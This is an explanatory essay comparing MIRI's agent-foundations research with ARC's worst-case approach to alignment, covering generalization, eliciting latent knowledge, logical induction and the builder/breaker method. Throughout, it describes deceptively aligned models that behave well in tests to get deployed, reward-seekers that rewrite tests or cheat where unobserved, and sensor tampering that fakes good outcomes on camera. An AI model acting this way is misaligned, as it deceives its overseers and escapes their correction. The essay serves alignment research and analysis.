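# Worst-case theory of machine learning as an alternative to agent foundations

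## The two kinds of theory and the problem they share

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that try to do what their developers and users want. Most research on it is experimental. Researchers train AI models, test them and study what goes wrong. A smaller part is theoretical, and theorists disagree about where to begin.

One school, agent foundations, studies how idealized agents should reason, make decisions and trust the successors they build. Its members think that nobody can reliably align an agent without first understanding what agents and goals are. For many years its center was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The other school, worst-case research, leaves agency undefined and starts from machine learning as developers practice it. Its members look for a way to train models such that nobody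 can describe a plausible way for the training to go badly wrong. Most of this research comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a younger nonprofit in Berkeley.

Both schools start from the same problem. Training shapes what a model does on its training inputs, but the people who rely on the model need to know what it will do on all other inputs.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

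A neural network is a long calculation that takes numbers representing a text or picture and combines them with adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce numbers representing an answer. The largest models have trillions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Developers start with random weights, run the network on an example, and measure the loss, which is how far its answer is from the desired one. For each weight, they calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then move the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous number of examples.

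A network with a single weight can illustrate one step of gradient descent. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, w starts at 1, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing w slightly reduces the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it from 1 to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6, the loss falls to 5.76, and further steps bring w close to 3.

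The only inputs this procedure uses are those in the training data. If there are two training examples, in which 1 should give 3 and 2 should give 6, the rules 3x and 3x + (x − 1)(x − 2) both fit, because the extra term is zero at 1 and at 2. Both have a loss of zero, so gradient descent would change neither. But on the input 10, the first gives 30 and the second gives 102. The rule a real network learns depends on its design, its starting weights and the details of training. Researchers call a network's behavior on new inputs generalization. Networks often generalize well, but nobody can yet derive from a large network's weights how broadly it will do so.

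More testing helps only up to a point. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account of ARC's work, gives illustrative numbers. Tests on random inputs might show that a model does something harmful at most once in a million inputs. If billions of people will use the model for years, its developers may want a bound closer to one in 10³⁰. A tester who sees no failures needs about three million random inputs to support the first bound with 95% confidence, and about 3 × 10³⁰ to support the second. Random tests also miss situations that testers cannot stage convincingly, such as a real opportunity to escape supervision.

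### Models that only look aligned

The problem with the two rules for multiplying by three also arises with honesty. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions, and every answer in their training data is correct. A model that tells the truth will fit the data perfectly, but so will a model that says whatever the questioner would take to be the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training then gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The two models give different answers only when the questioner is wrong, which is also when an honest answer would be most useful.

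Alignment researchers worry about several versions of this problem, which they describe in terms of what a model "wants" or "tries" to do. These words are shorthand for a calculation that selects the actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. The two schools disagree, among other things, about whether this shorthand needs a theory of agency behind it.

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, and it would stop if good behavior no longer served that goal. For example, a model's goal might be to have people deploy it as widely as possible. If it did harm in a test, its developers would retrain it or shelve it, so it is helpful in every test, including those meant to expose it. Its loss is therefore as low as that of a model that is simply helpful. Further training may make it more capable without changing its goal, because the goal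 never produces an error for gradient descent to correct. Its behavior differs from the helpful model's only once the developers can no longer switch it off.

Reward-seeking comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which developers let a model act and then score the result. A reward-seeking model pursues this score, called the reward, instead of the task the score should measure. For example, a model told to repair a program until it passes its tests may rewrite the tests. If the developers notice and penalize this, they favor models that leave tests alone, but they equally favor models that tamper only where nobody will catch them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, writes that training agents to get as much reward as they can could motivate them to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. He adds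 that recent public incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

A reward-seeker may have no goal beyond the current task, and people sometimes catch it cheating. A deceptively aligned model with a long-term goal has a strong incentive to look better than an ordinary model, so good test results are weak evidence that a model is not deceptively aligned.

In sensor tampering, a model interferes with the instruments people use to judge its work. Christiano gave an example in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. An AI system proposes plans, and people choose among them by watching predicted videos of the future. In one such future everything is terrible, but there is "a nice little village set up in front of the camera". A system that deliberately builds the village and keeps the camera from turning away must, somewhere in its calculations, represent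 what lies outside the frame. The model therefore contains the information people need but leaves it out of its outputs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes a passage in which ARC asks how to train a model to report such facts. This problem, ELK for short, became the center of ARC's early work.

### MIRI and ARC

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was entirely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, including the problem of embedded agency, which asks how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent. Between 2017 and 2020 it gave priority to a more engineering-heavy program, which MIRI's leaders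 judged by the end of 2020 to have largely failed.

MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. The agent foundations team, which included the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, left in June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. In its newsletter that month, MIRI praised the team's work and said they parted because AI had advanced so fast that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. That pessimism was about time, so it leaves open whether the theory was the right one to build. By late 2025 MIRI described itself as housing a communications team and a governance team, and work on agent foundations continues mostly elsewhere.

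Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after four years leading alignment research at OpenAI. He later worked on AI safety for the US government. By early August 2026 he had returned to ARC as executive director, and in September he also joined the nonprofit board that controls OpenAI. ARC describes its current work as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior, which derive what a network does from its internal workings.

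ARC once also housed ARC Evals, a group that tested what existing AI models could do, especially whether they could do anything dangerous. In September 2023 the group announced that it would separate from ARC, and in December it became an independent nonprofit called METR. Older news reports of "ARC" testing a company's new model are about this group, whose evaluations are not part of the theory.

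Christiano told Filan that his disagreement with MIRI stems from a question about the nature of intelligence. Gradient descent may produce a model that combines useful knowledge of the world with an intention nobody wants. Christiano hopes to change the training so that it produces the knowledge without the intention, which would let people use the knowledge for their own purposes. MIRI's view, as he reports it, is that the two may be inseparable, because there is a core to being a capable agent and it makes little sense to speak of intelligence apart from the goal it developed to serve. He added that he was mostly working on other obstacles to separating them. Critics of ARC therefore have some reason to ask whether its research avoids the obstacle that MIRI considers central.

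The two schools thus disagree about which concepts alignment needs to clarify. If knowledge and goals cannot be separated, the missing concept is agency, and a theory of training that lacks it will eventually fail to describe some agent. If they can be separated, it may be enough to understand what models know and why they behave as they do. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives an example of this second kind of question. A camera monitors a diamond in a vault, and the picture still shows the diamond. Researchers want to know whether it appears there for the normal reason, and they can ask this without defining an agent.

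### "Worst case" as a standard of proof

"Worst-case research" refers to a rule for accepting and rejecting ideas, not a prediction that things will go badly. The Alignment Research Center is unsatisfied with a training algorithm if its researchers can see any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. One researcher proposes a strategy, another looks for such a story, and finding one is enough to reject the strategy. Computer scientists use "worst-case" in a related sense when they require an algorithm to run fast on every possible input, including very rare ones. Cryptographers similarly abandon a cipher when someone describes a practical attack, without first estimating how likely anyone is to carry it out.

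Christiano told Filan that at this stage of the work he was "pretty lax about the plausibility of the doom stories". He accepts cases in which gradient descent learns something very unrealistic, if they are hard enough to force a change in the algorithm. He reasons that simple, extreme cases are easier to think about, and that an algorithm that never produces a deliberately harmful model should handle them too.

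Christiano's worst-case method does not depend on his forecasts. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these numbers expressed a subjective belief and did not come from a precise model. Two months later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported a higher figure for the coming year. A story that shows how a training strategy fails is enough to reject the strategy at either level of risk. MIRI's forecast is much worse ("The default outcome is lethal"), but the method of agent foundations does not depend on that forecast either.

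The argument for such a strict rule is that nobody knows how networks much more capable than today's will generalize. A strategy that works only if they generalize favorably relies on a guess, while one that works for every plausible way they might generalize could be used before anyone knows which is right. This would still not be a mathematical proof that the strategy works, because "plausible" has no exact definition and there may be a failure story that nobody has thought of.

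The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the rule may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A rejected strategy may therefore work well in practice. For example, Christiano did foundational work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgments of its outputs. This method fails the worst-case standard because a model could learn to produce results that only look good to the people judging them. Yet when he returned to ARC in 2026, Christiano guessed that there was only a 20 to 30% chance of existing alignment and control methods breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

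## What a theory of ideal agents is meant to deliver

MIRI published its agenda for this kind of theory in December 2014. It adopted the name "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish the work from a second agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The case for the agenda starts from the limits of testing. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board would have missed this solution, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

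Soares and Fallenstein conclude that developers of a system smarter than people need a formal understanding of why it will keep working outside the tests. This includes knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Theorists can start defining the problem now, but they can't explain why a system works until it has been designed.

### The unlimited-computation test

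Soares looks for the parts of the problem that nobody understands by asking what researchers still couldn't do if the task were far simpler. In an essay for MIRI (2015), he imagines a computer the size of Jupiter and a simple goal, to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Even then, nobody knows what program to run on the computer to pursue that goal.

Some tasks become easy with unlimited computing power. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A program could treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that contradict what the box has done so far, give more weight to simpler ones, and choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works in roughly this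 way. In principle, it can solve any problem that consists of earning a high score from something it cannot tamper with.

If the agent can break the box, the plan with the highest score is probably to open it and tamper with the score. Diamonds raise a further difficulty, because nothing in the world supplies a score for them. The program would have to count the diamond in its own predictions, but AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs that predict only what its sensors will report. Nobody knows how to build a world-model in which a program can reliably find the carbon atoms. The program might also learn that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it would then have to recognize diamond in a model that no longer treats atoms as basic.

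Soares compares this with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No real computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. But Poe could not even have begun to write a practical chess program, because he lacked the concept of a search tree, and Soares thinks alignment researchers are in the same position.

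*Unbounded analysis*, a wiki article on this method, warns that some errors go unnoticed because nobody can run the resulting programs, and that a theorist may simplify away the thing that was confusing. For example, an agent could decide whether to trust a successor by simulating it exactly, but only if the successor is smaller than the agent. This leaves out the interesting question, which is how to trust a successor that is more capable.

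### Why a rough idea of a goal might fail

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that a rough definition of a goal will not be good enough, even if nobody can give an exact one. His reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that tracks what people want stops tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure hard. He illustrates this with the story of a Soviet nail factory, which made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails and made nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

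This problem arises when optimization reaches unusual cases in which the measure's error is large. Errors that are small everywhere do not cause it, because if a measure never differs from the true value by more than ε, whatever scores highest on the measure has a true value within 2ε of the best possible.

Wentworth's example of a concept that survives optimization is mutual information, which measures everything that one signal reveals about another. Engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio might design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, but the device can still leak. If the internal signal X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the radio transmits X², the correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, yet a listener can always tell whether X is 0. The mutual information here is about 0.92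 bits. If it were zero, no listener could learn anything about X from the radio signal, however clever the analysis.

Wentworth calls such a formulation the "True Name" of a concept, and wants one for goals, optimization and other components of agency. Mutual information is one for secrecy, but secrecy was always a question about probabilities. It is an open question whether anything as exact exists for human values, or for what it means to have a goal.

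### The argument in steps

Put together, these texts support the following argument:

1. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could write a program that reliably pursues a simple goal in the real world, let alone a program that pursues human goals.
2. What is missing is therefore conceptual: an exact account of goals, world-models and agents.
3. Developers who lack these concepts have to aim at rough substitutes for what they want.
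4. Strong optimization breaks rough substitutes, and the failures can look like success until it is too late to correct them.
5. Ordinary AI research is unlikely to supply the missing concepts in time, because developers can build very capable systems without them.

The conclusion is that theorists should clarify agency before anyone builds a very powerful agent. The success of large neural networks does not refute this argument, because Soares and Fallenstein expected that people might build superintelligent systems with poorly understood methods, and they doubted that anyone could align such systems.

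A critic would most likely deny premise 2, that the missing piece is an account of agency. Developers can often train a program to do things they could not write rules for. Soares and Fallenstein themselves point out that nobody could plausibly write a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, but people can write a program that learns one. The missing piece in alignment might likewise be a training method, such as a way to reward honest answers that people cannot check. So a researcher at ARC can accept that unlimited computing power would not be enough and still work on training instead of agency. Soares allowed for something like this in 2015, when he mentioned that other researchers were asking whether alignment could be reduced to predicting human behavior reliably.

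Other critics would deny that failures will stay hidden until it is too late. Manufacturers made good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets, and people used unbreakable ciphers before anyone could prove them unbreakable. Wentworth acknowledges both cases but replies that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong along the way, and that an alignment method whose results only looked good would give its developers no warning. His reply is strong if there is a single, decisive deployment, but weaker if developers can catch failures in less powerful systems first.

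### Agents inside the world

AIXI is separate from its environment and affects it only through fixed inputs and outputs, as a person affects a video game through a controller. Real agents are part of the world they act on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant divide the resulting confusion into four connected problem areas:

- **Decision theory** concerns how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is one more fact about the world.
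- **Embedded world-models** are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world they describe.
- **Robust delegation** concerns how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or improve itself, without losing its original goals.
- **Subsystem alignment** concerns how to keep the parts of an agent from pursuing goals that conflict with those of the whole.

A choice between $5 and $10 illustrates the difficulty with decision theory. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible, knows its own program, and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. It will take the $5 if it finds a proof of the sentence "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $0". If it finds one, the sentence is true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Löb's theorem holds that if a system can prove "if this sentence is provable,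 it is true", it can also prove the sentence. A sufficiently long search therefore finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Nobody expects a real AI system to lose money in this way. Demski and Garrabrant take the puzzle as a sign that the standard concept of choosing fails for an agent that can reason about itself.

### Logical induction

The best-known finished result of this program concerns uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out but hasn't yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has not calculated it might reasonably give a probability of 10% to its being a 7, but standard probability theory does not allow this. The theory requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies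 that it is, and a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An embedded agent cannot meet this standard because it is too small to finish every calculation that matters to it, including many about what other programs will do.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, the reasoner gives a mathematical sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover outputs a growing list of proved sentences. The reasoner should give sentences good prices long before the prover settles them.

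A trader is a program that sees each day's prices and places orders. Many of its shares will concern sentences that nobody has settled, so their value is uncertain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same result, values the trader's holdings under every way of calling sentences true or false that is consistent with what the prover has published so far. A trader exploits the market if, across these valuations, its possible gains grow without limit over time while its possible losses never exceed a fixed sum. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, where "efficient" means that the trader's running time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

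Suppose that on each day n, the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. About a tenth of the digits calculated so far are 7s, so a trader who sells 1,000 of these shares takes in $500 and pays out about $100. It can sell a few at a time and wait for the prover to settle them, so it never risks much. The price of 50 cents therefore fails the criterion. If no efficient program can predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents.

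Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce prices that satisfy the criterion. The proof relies on a rule that a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. For example, a trader in a single sentence might order 1 − 2p shares at price p, buying below 50 cents and selling above. At 50 cents this trader orders nothing, so it cannot profit. Because orders change continuously, any trader who buys at $0 and sells at $1 must have such a point in between. A trader who still buys at $1 or still sells at $0 cannot profit at that price, because a share always pays between $0 and $1. The algorithm gradually combines all efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into one. Every day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, and these amounts shrink so fast that their total stays bounded.

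Many guarantees follow, because a trader could profit if any of them failed. For instance, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents per share on every swing. Prices must therefore settle. In the limit they obey the laws of probability, and they never settle at 0 or 1 for a sentence that the prover can neither prove nor refute. The reasoner also learns any pattern in mathematical truths that an efficient program can detect, often long before the prover confirms it, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The 2017 paper lists twelve properties that a good reasoner of this kind should have. The reasoner was designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed.

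None of this tells a developer how to train a model. The theorem concerns a sequence of probabilities, so it involves no weights, training data or goals. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", since it uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether they satisfy the criterion, so a reasoner could be wrong about everything for its first billion days and still qualify. (ARC's heuristic estimators also assign credence to unproved mathematics, but ARC wants to apply them to trained networks.)

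### From theorems to a safe system

Soares never meant anyone to run such algorithms. He takes probability theory as his example, because it helps engineers design reliable systems even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. Theorists would first solve a problem in principle, assuming unlimited computing power. Engineers would then look for practical approximations and use the ideal solution to work out when each will fail. Wentworth describes a use closer to machine learning. With an exact definition of an optimizer and its goal, researchers could inspect a trained network for goals its developers did not intend. Logical induction does not provide that definition, so it is still a long way from being applicable to trained networks.

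Yudkowsky defends this indirect approach in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. Its characters have aircraft but not Newton's physics or calculus. Most of them expect to reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering. A group of mathematicians instead studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. They don't plan to launch anything from a cannon, but they think anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so they find their own failure to solve it alarming. One of them says the aim is "to get past an approximately 0% chance of success".

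The dialogue makes the strategy easy to understand, but it provides little evidence that alignment is in the same state. Readers side with the mathematicians because they already know that orbits obey simple laws, but nobody knows whether agency does too.

Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering, and say they are usually not trying to link a research problem to a specific way AI could fail. They hope that enough insights will eventually make alignment more manageable, but leave open whether any particular insight is necessary. This position is easier to defend than the claim that clarity about agency must come first, but it gives outsiders no clear way to judge progress.

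Independent researchers and some academic philosophers now carry on the work and have met at an Agent Foundations Workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. They still disagree about its methods. In June 2026, in posts that linked to Wentworth's essay, they debated whether the field needs empirical grounding and whether its basic project is possible.

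## How worst-case research proposes and breaks training strategies

Christiano expects that alignment researchers will at some point need a better understanding of optimization, or of how to reason well with limited computing power. But he told Filan that such topics are much harder to study when nobody can say what the understanding is for. He would rather start by designing a training algorithm and keep going until he runs into a concept he lacks, because by then he knows what he needs a theory of it to do.

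He described this way of working in *My research methodology* (2021). His goal is narrower than solving alignment as a whole. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

### The procedure

The work goes in a loop:

1. Start from an unaligned benchmark, an ordinary way of training a capable system that makes no attempt to avoid the danger.
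2. Propose a competitive algorithm that should avoid it.
3. Tell a plausible story in which this algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned model, or one that cannot compete with the benchmark.
4. Fill in details until the story either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
5. If the story holds, repair or replace the algorithm and go back to step 3.

Christiano told Filan that he usually builds such a story by writing a few lines of code that a network might have learned to execute, describing a simple world in which that code gets good results, and making an assumption about gradient descent that fits current knowledge, such as that it finds the simplest program with a given loss. For example, the code might consider actions until it finds one that it predicts will put smiling faces on camera, in a world where the easiest way to do that is to kill everyone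 and put smiles in front of the lens. He can then write down the program he would have preferred, which reports everything it predicts, including that the people are dead. Finally, he looks for a training objective that would favor the preferred program over the bad one.

Christiano described himself as alternating between proposing strategies and looking for counterexamples. ARC later presented these two roles as a dialogue between a builder and a breaker.

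A comment on *My research methodology* describes the loop formally. The researcher wants to show that some strategy s is safe in every plausible world w, or ∃s ∀w Safe(s, w). Searching over strategies and worlds at once is hard, so the researcher keeps a short list of troublesome worlds, finds a strategy that is safe in all of them, looks for a new world in which it fails, and adds that world to the list. Since the list only grows, each new strategy must also be safe in the worlds where earlier ones failed. Some software that writes programs automatically uses the same loop, but there a computer can sometimes confirm that no failing case is left.

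The work can succeed by producing either a precise algorithm that nobody can break or an explanation of why every known strategy fails. Christiano would then implement and test the algorithm, which he expected to require far more resources than the theory. The explanation would ideally be a single simple case in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. A researcher who is stuck can also add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it, as long as people would be willing to rely on the assumption.

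In 2021 Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He told Filan that if the theory wasn't making progress, he would probably know by the end of 2022 and could wind it down; ARC was still doing theory in 2026.

### Three strategies and their counterexamples

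Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. As in his story of the staged village, people judge plans by watching predicted videos. One model predicts what the cameras will record, a second learns to predict how people will rate the videos, and the system searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

Suppose the first model predicts the world better than the raters can. Some plans will gain influence in ways that its calculations capture but a person watching the video cannot see, and the system can use this influence to tamper with the cameras. If the best real future would be rated 7 and a staged one 10, the search will return the staged one, even though every part of the system works as designed. Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. He still rejected the strategy, because he saw no contradiction between the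 story and anything he knew. He checked this by filling in details, such as what security flaw the plan might introduce and why corrupting the measurements would raise the score.

Iterated amplification is meant to solve this problem by giving raters AI assistants that point out consequences people would miss. Each generation of assistants helps people train a slightly more capable one. In reverse, this process splits the hardest task the AI can do into simpler and simpler pieces, until a person could do each one alone.

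Knowledge learned from data does not split up in this way. Christiano's example for Filan was the height of the Eiffel Tower. Somebody has to go and look, because nobody can work it out by answering simpler questions. Gradient descent processes an enormous amount of data and stores the results in the weights. The finished model cannot repeat that process, and the intermediate steps are too numerous to store.

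In the counterexample, a model trained on video learns enough physics to predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running, and no assistant can check those predictions. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, while those who use it again get plans that fake a good future on camera. The same problem could also defeat related methods, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that nobody had yet written up a very clean argument that amplification must fail.

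Imitative generalization tries to get the knowledge into a form that people can use. Instead of adjusting weights that nobody can read, developers search for a reference manual, z, that lets people predict the data, D, for themselves. The search looks for the manual with the highest value of

log₂ P(z) + log₂ P(D | z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the manual, and the second measures how well they can predict the data using it. The hope is that people can then use the manual to work out whether somebody has tampered with a camera.

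To break this strategy, Christiano imagined an AI that models the world only in terms of atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms, and reads its predicted video directly off the simulated computer that stores the recording. The manual must then contain the whole atomic description. To locate people, readers also need a passage, e, explaining which atoms make up a person. But e is an extra claim, so it can only make the manual less probable, and it doesn't improve the predictions of the video. If readers give e a probability of ½, including it adds a penalty of one bit. The search therefore leaves e out, and the readers can't tell which atoms are people.

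This story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world it would have to simulate, and it cannot simulate itself in full detail. Christiano breathed "a temporary sigh of relief" and then repaired the story. In the new version, the AI has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts may still be lower-level than human ones, or alien. The passage that would translate them into human terms still has a drawback and no benefit. He concluded that this version could probably happen, and returned to improving or replacing the strategy.

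One reader asked why people wouldn't reject the manual after noticing that it left out everything they cared about. They could, but they would then have no competitive system, and the formula would give them no way to search for a better manual. In its work on ELK, ARC studied this problem of how to get a model's knowledge out in terms that people can use.

### When a story is good enough

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, liked the method but asked how compelling a failure story must be before the researcher looks for a new algorithm. Years earlier, people had objected that amplification could not handle translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. Shah thought this was essentially the same as the later objection about off-screen events, so he wondered what had changed. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something shows it is not, and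 that he had probably always had a story about how amplification might fail. But his picture of the solution had changed. He had once hoped that the learning itself could take place inside the amplification process.

Shah also offered a template for a failure story that seems to break any algorithm. The designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance except that one, and the model does something terrible when it arises. Christiano said he starts from much the same place, but then asks what the rule is, why it fits the training data and why it would lead the model to kill anyone. He tries to rule the story out by finding another model that would do better in training, or that gradient descent would learn more easily. If a limited number of attempts fail, he accepts the story. Shah did not object to this method, but said it took so much intuition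 that he could not apply it himself. This is a serious weakness, because two careful researchers may disagree about whether a strategy has failed and have no definition to settle the matter.

Many of the stories involve networks that do something far simpler than any real network does, such as deducing facts from a fixed list of axioms. *My research methodology* defends this by arguing that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or physical simulation, and that a technique that fails for simple reasoning is unlikely to work for complicated reasoning. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that researchers can understand, but also more likely to have some part that they can't.

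Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked whether Christiano's standard was the middle step of a ladder:

1. **Naive alignment:** researchers can tell a story about how their scheme works.
2. **Typical-case alignment:** they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case alignment:** they have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure.
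4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument that the scheme is safe, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

Kokotajlo associated the top step with MIRI. Christiano saw little difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, because the best remaining failure story should become less plausible as the work goes on. He thought of security mindset as a later stage of the same research, when someone who has spent a long time failing to find a counterexample can ask why and try to turn the answer into an argument.

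### Secrets, graphs and bridges

Christiano's main precedent for working with such a loose standard is early cryptography. He says cryptographers worked by telling a story about how somebody learns something about your secret. This gradually became an exact definition, semantic security, which requires that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learn essentially nothing about a message from its encrypted form. He hopes that "plausible failure story" is likewise an early version of a precise idea.

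Christiano's analogy with algorithm design is weaker than he would like, because nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a network. A computer scientist who wants to break an algorithm for analyzing networks might ask what it does with two dense clusters joined by only two links. That description is also vague, but anyone who doubts the example can list every point and link. Christiano accepts that this gives the computer scientist's intuitions a firmer basis, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole network.

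Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, asked why the comparison had made him more pessimistic but not Christiano. Christiano answered that security proofs usually rule out only some kinds of attack, and that theorists can often describe the attacks that remain. In his experience, systems fail mainly because people do not care enough about security. But he acknowledged that he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where experts' analyses had been subtly wrong.

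Yudkowsky objected to the essay's original wording, which called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". He found this a bizarre description, since he and Christiano agreed that such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. A newcomer might conclude that it happens only if somebody adds special code. Christiano changed the wording but kept the idea. He would also call it strange and extreme if opening a compressed file made a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, even though that may well happen if programmers take no precautions. He would expect good programmers to be able to prevent it. He also denied that people's actual attempts to build useful AI will have the same result as optimizing for almost anything.

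Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet new bridges almost never do. The reply was that somebody has to know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI. This exchange is more relevant to Christiano's odds that a worst-case solution exists than to his method. One reason he expects a solution is his feeling that the failure must be preventable, and the bridge example shows that this feeling proves little before anyone has a working design.

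### The same game in agent foundations

Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, uses the method too. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* he treats it as a cooperative game in which the builder tries not to miss a good plan and the breaker tries not to let a bad one through. The builder should argue for safety from a few clearly stated, plausible assumptions, and the breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible.

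Demski's version allows probabilistic arguments. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker answers that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, it is small enough for the builder to ignore.

Demski finds that words such as "agent", "optimization" and "values" keep coming up when people play this game, and that confusion about them stops players from making a plan more precise. Agent foundations can then try to clarify those words. Christiano told Filan that when he meets a question about optimization, he instead reads what others have written about it and goes on designing the algorithm. Both men use the game to find missing concepts, but Demski then studies those concepts for their own sake.

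This also gives agent foundations a more modest aim than Wentworth's search for concepts that survive unlimited optimization. Demski's example is the quantilizer, a proposed AI system that picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the actions a trusted source might take, instead of choosing the action with the highest score. If the source would cause a catastrophe once in a million actions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000, because restricting the choice to 1% of the actions multiplies any probability by at most 100. The guarantee disappears if the system optimizes much harder, but the theory defines the level of optimization at which this happens.

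Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, complained in the comments that the game leads people to accept one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave the example of a network that first learns by imitation and then receives rewards for approaching diamonds. He conjectured that it would not start with a detailed model of its own training, and that if the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, it might never develop a drive to please the training process. A breaker tends to conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning has failed, when researchers could instead run experiments to find which settings produce which result.

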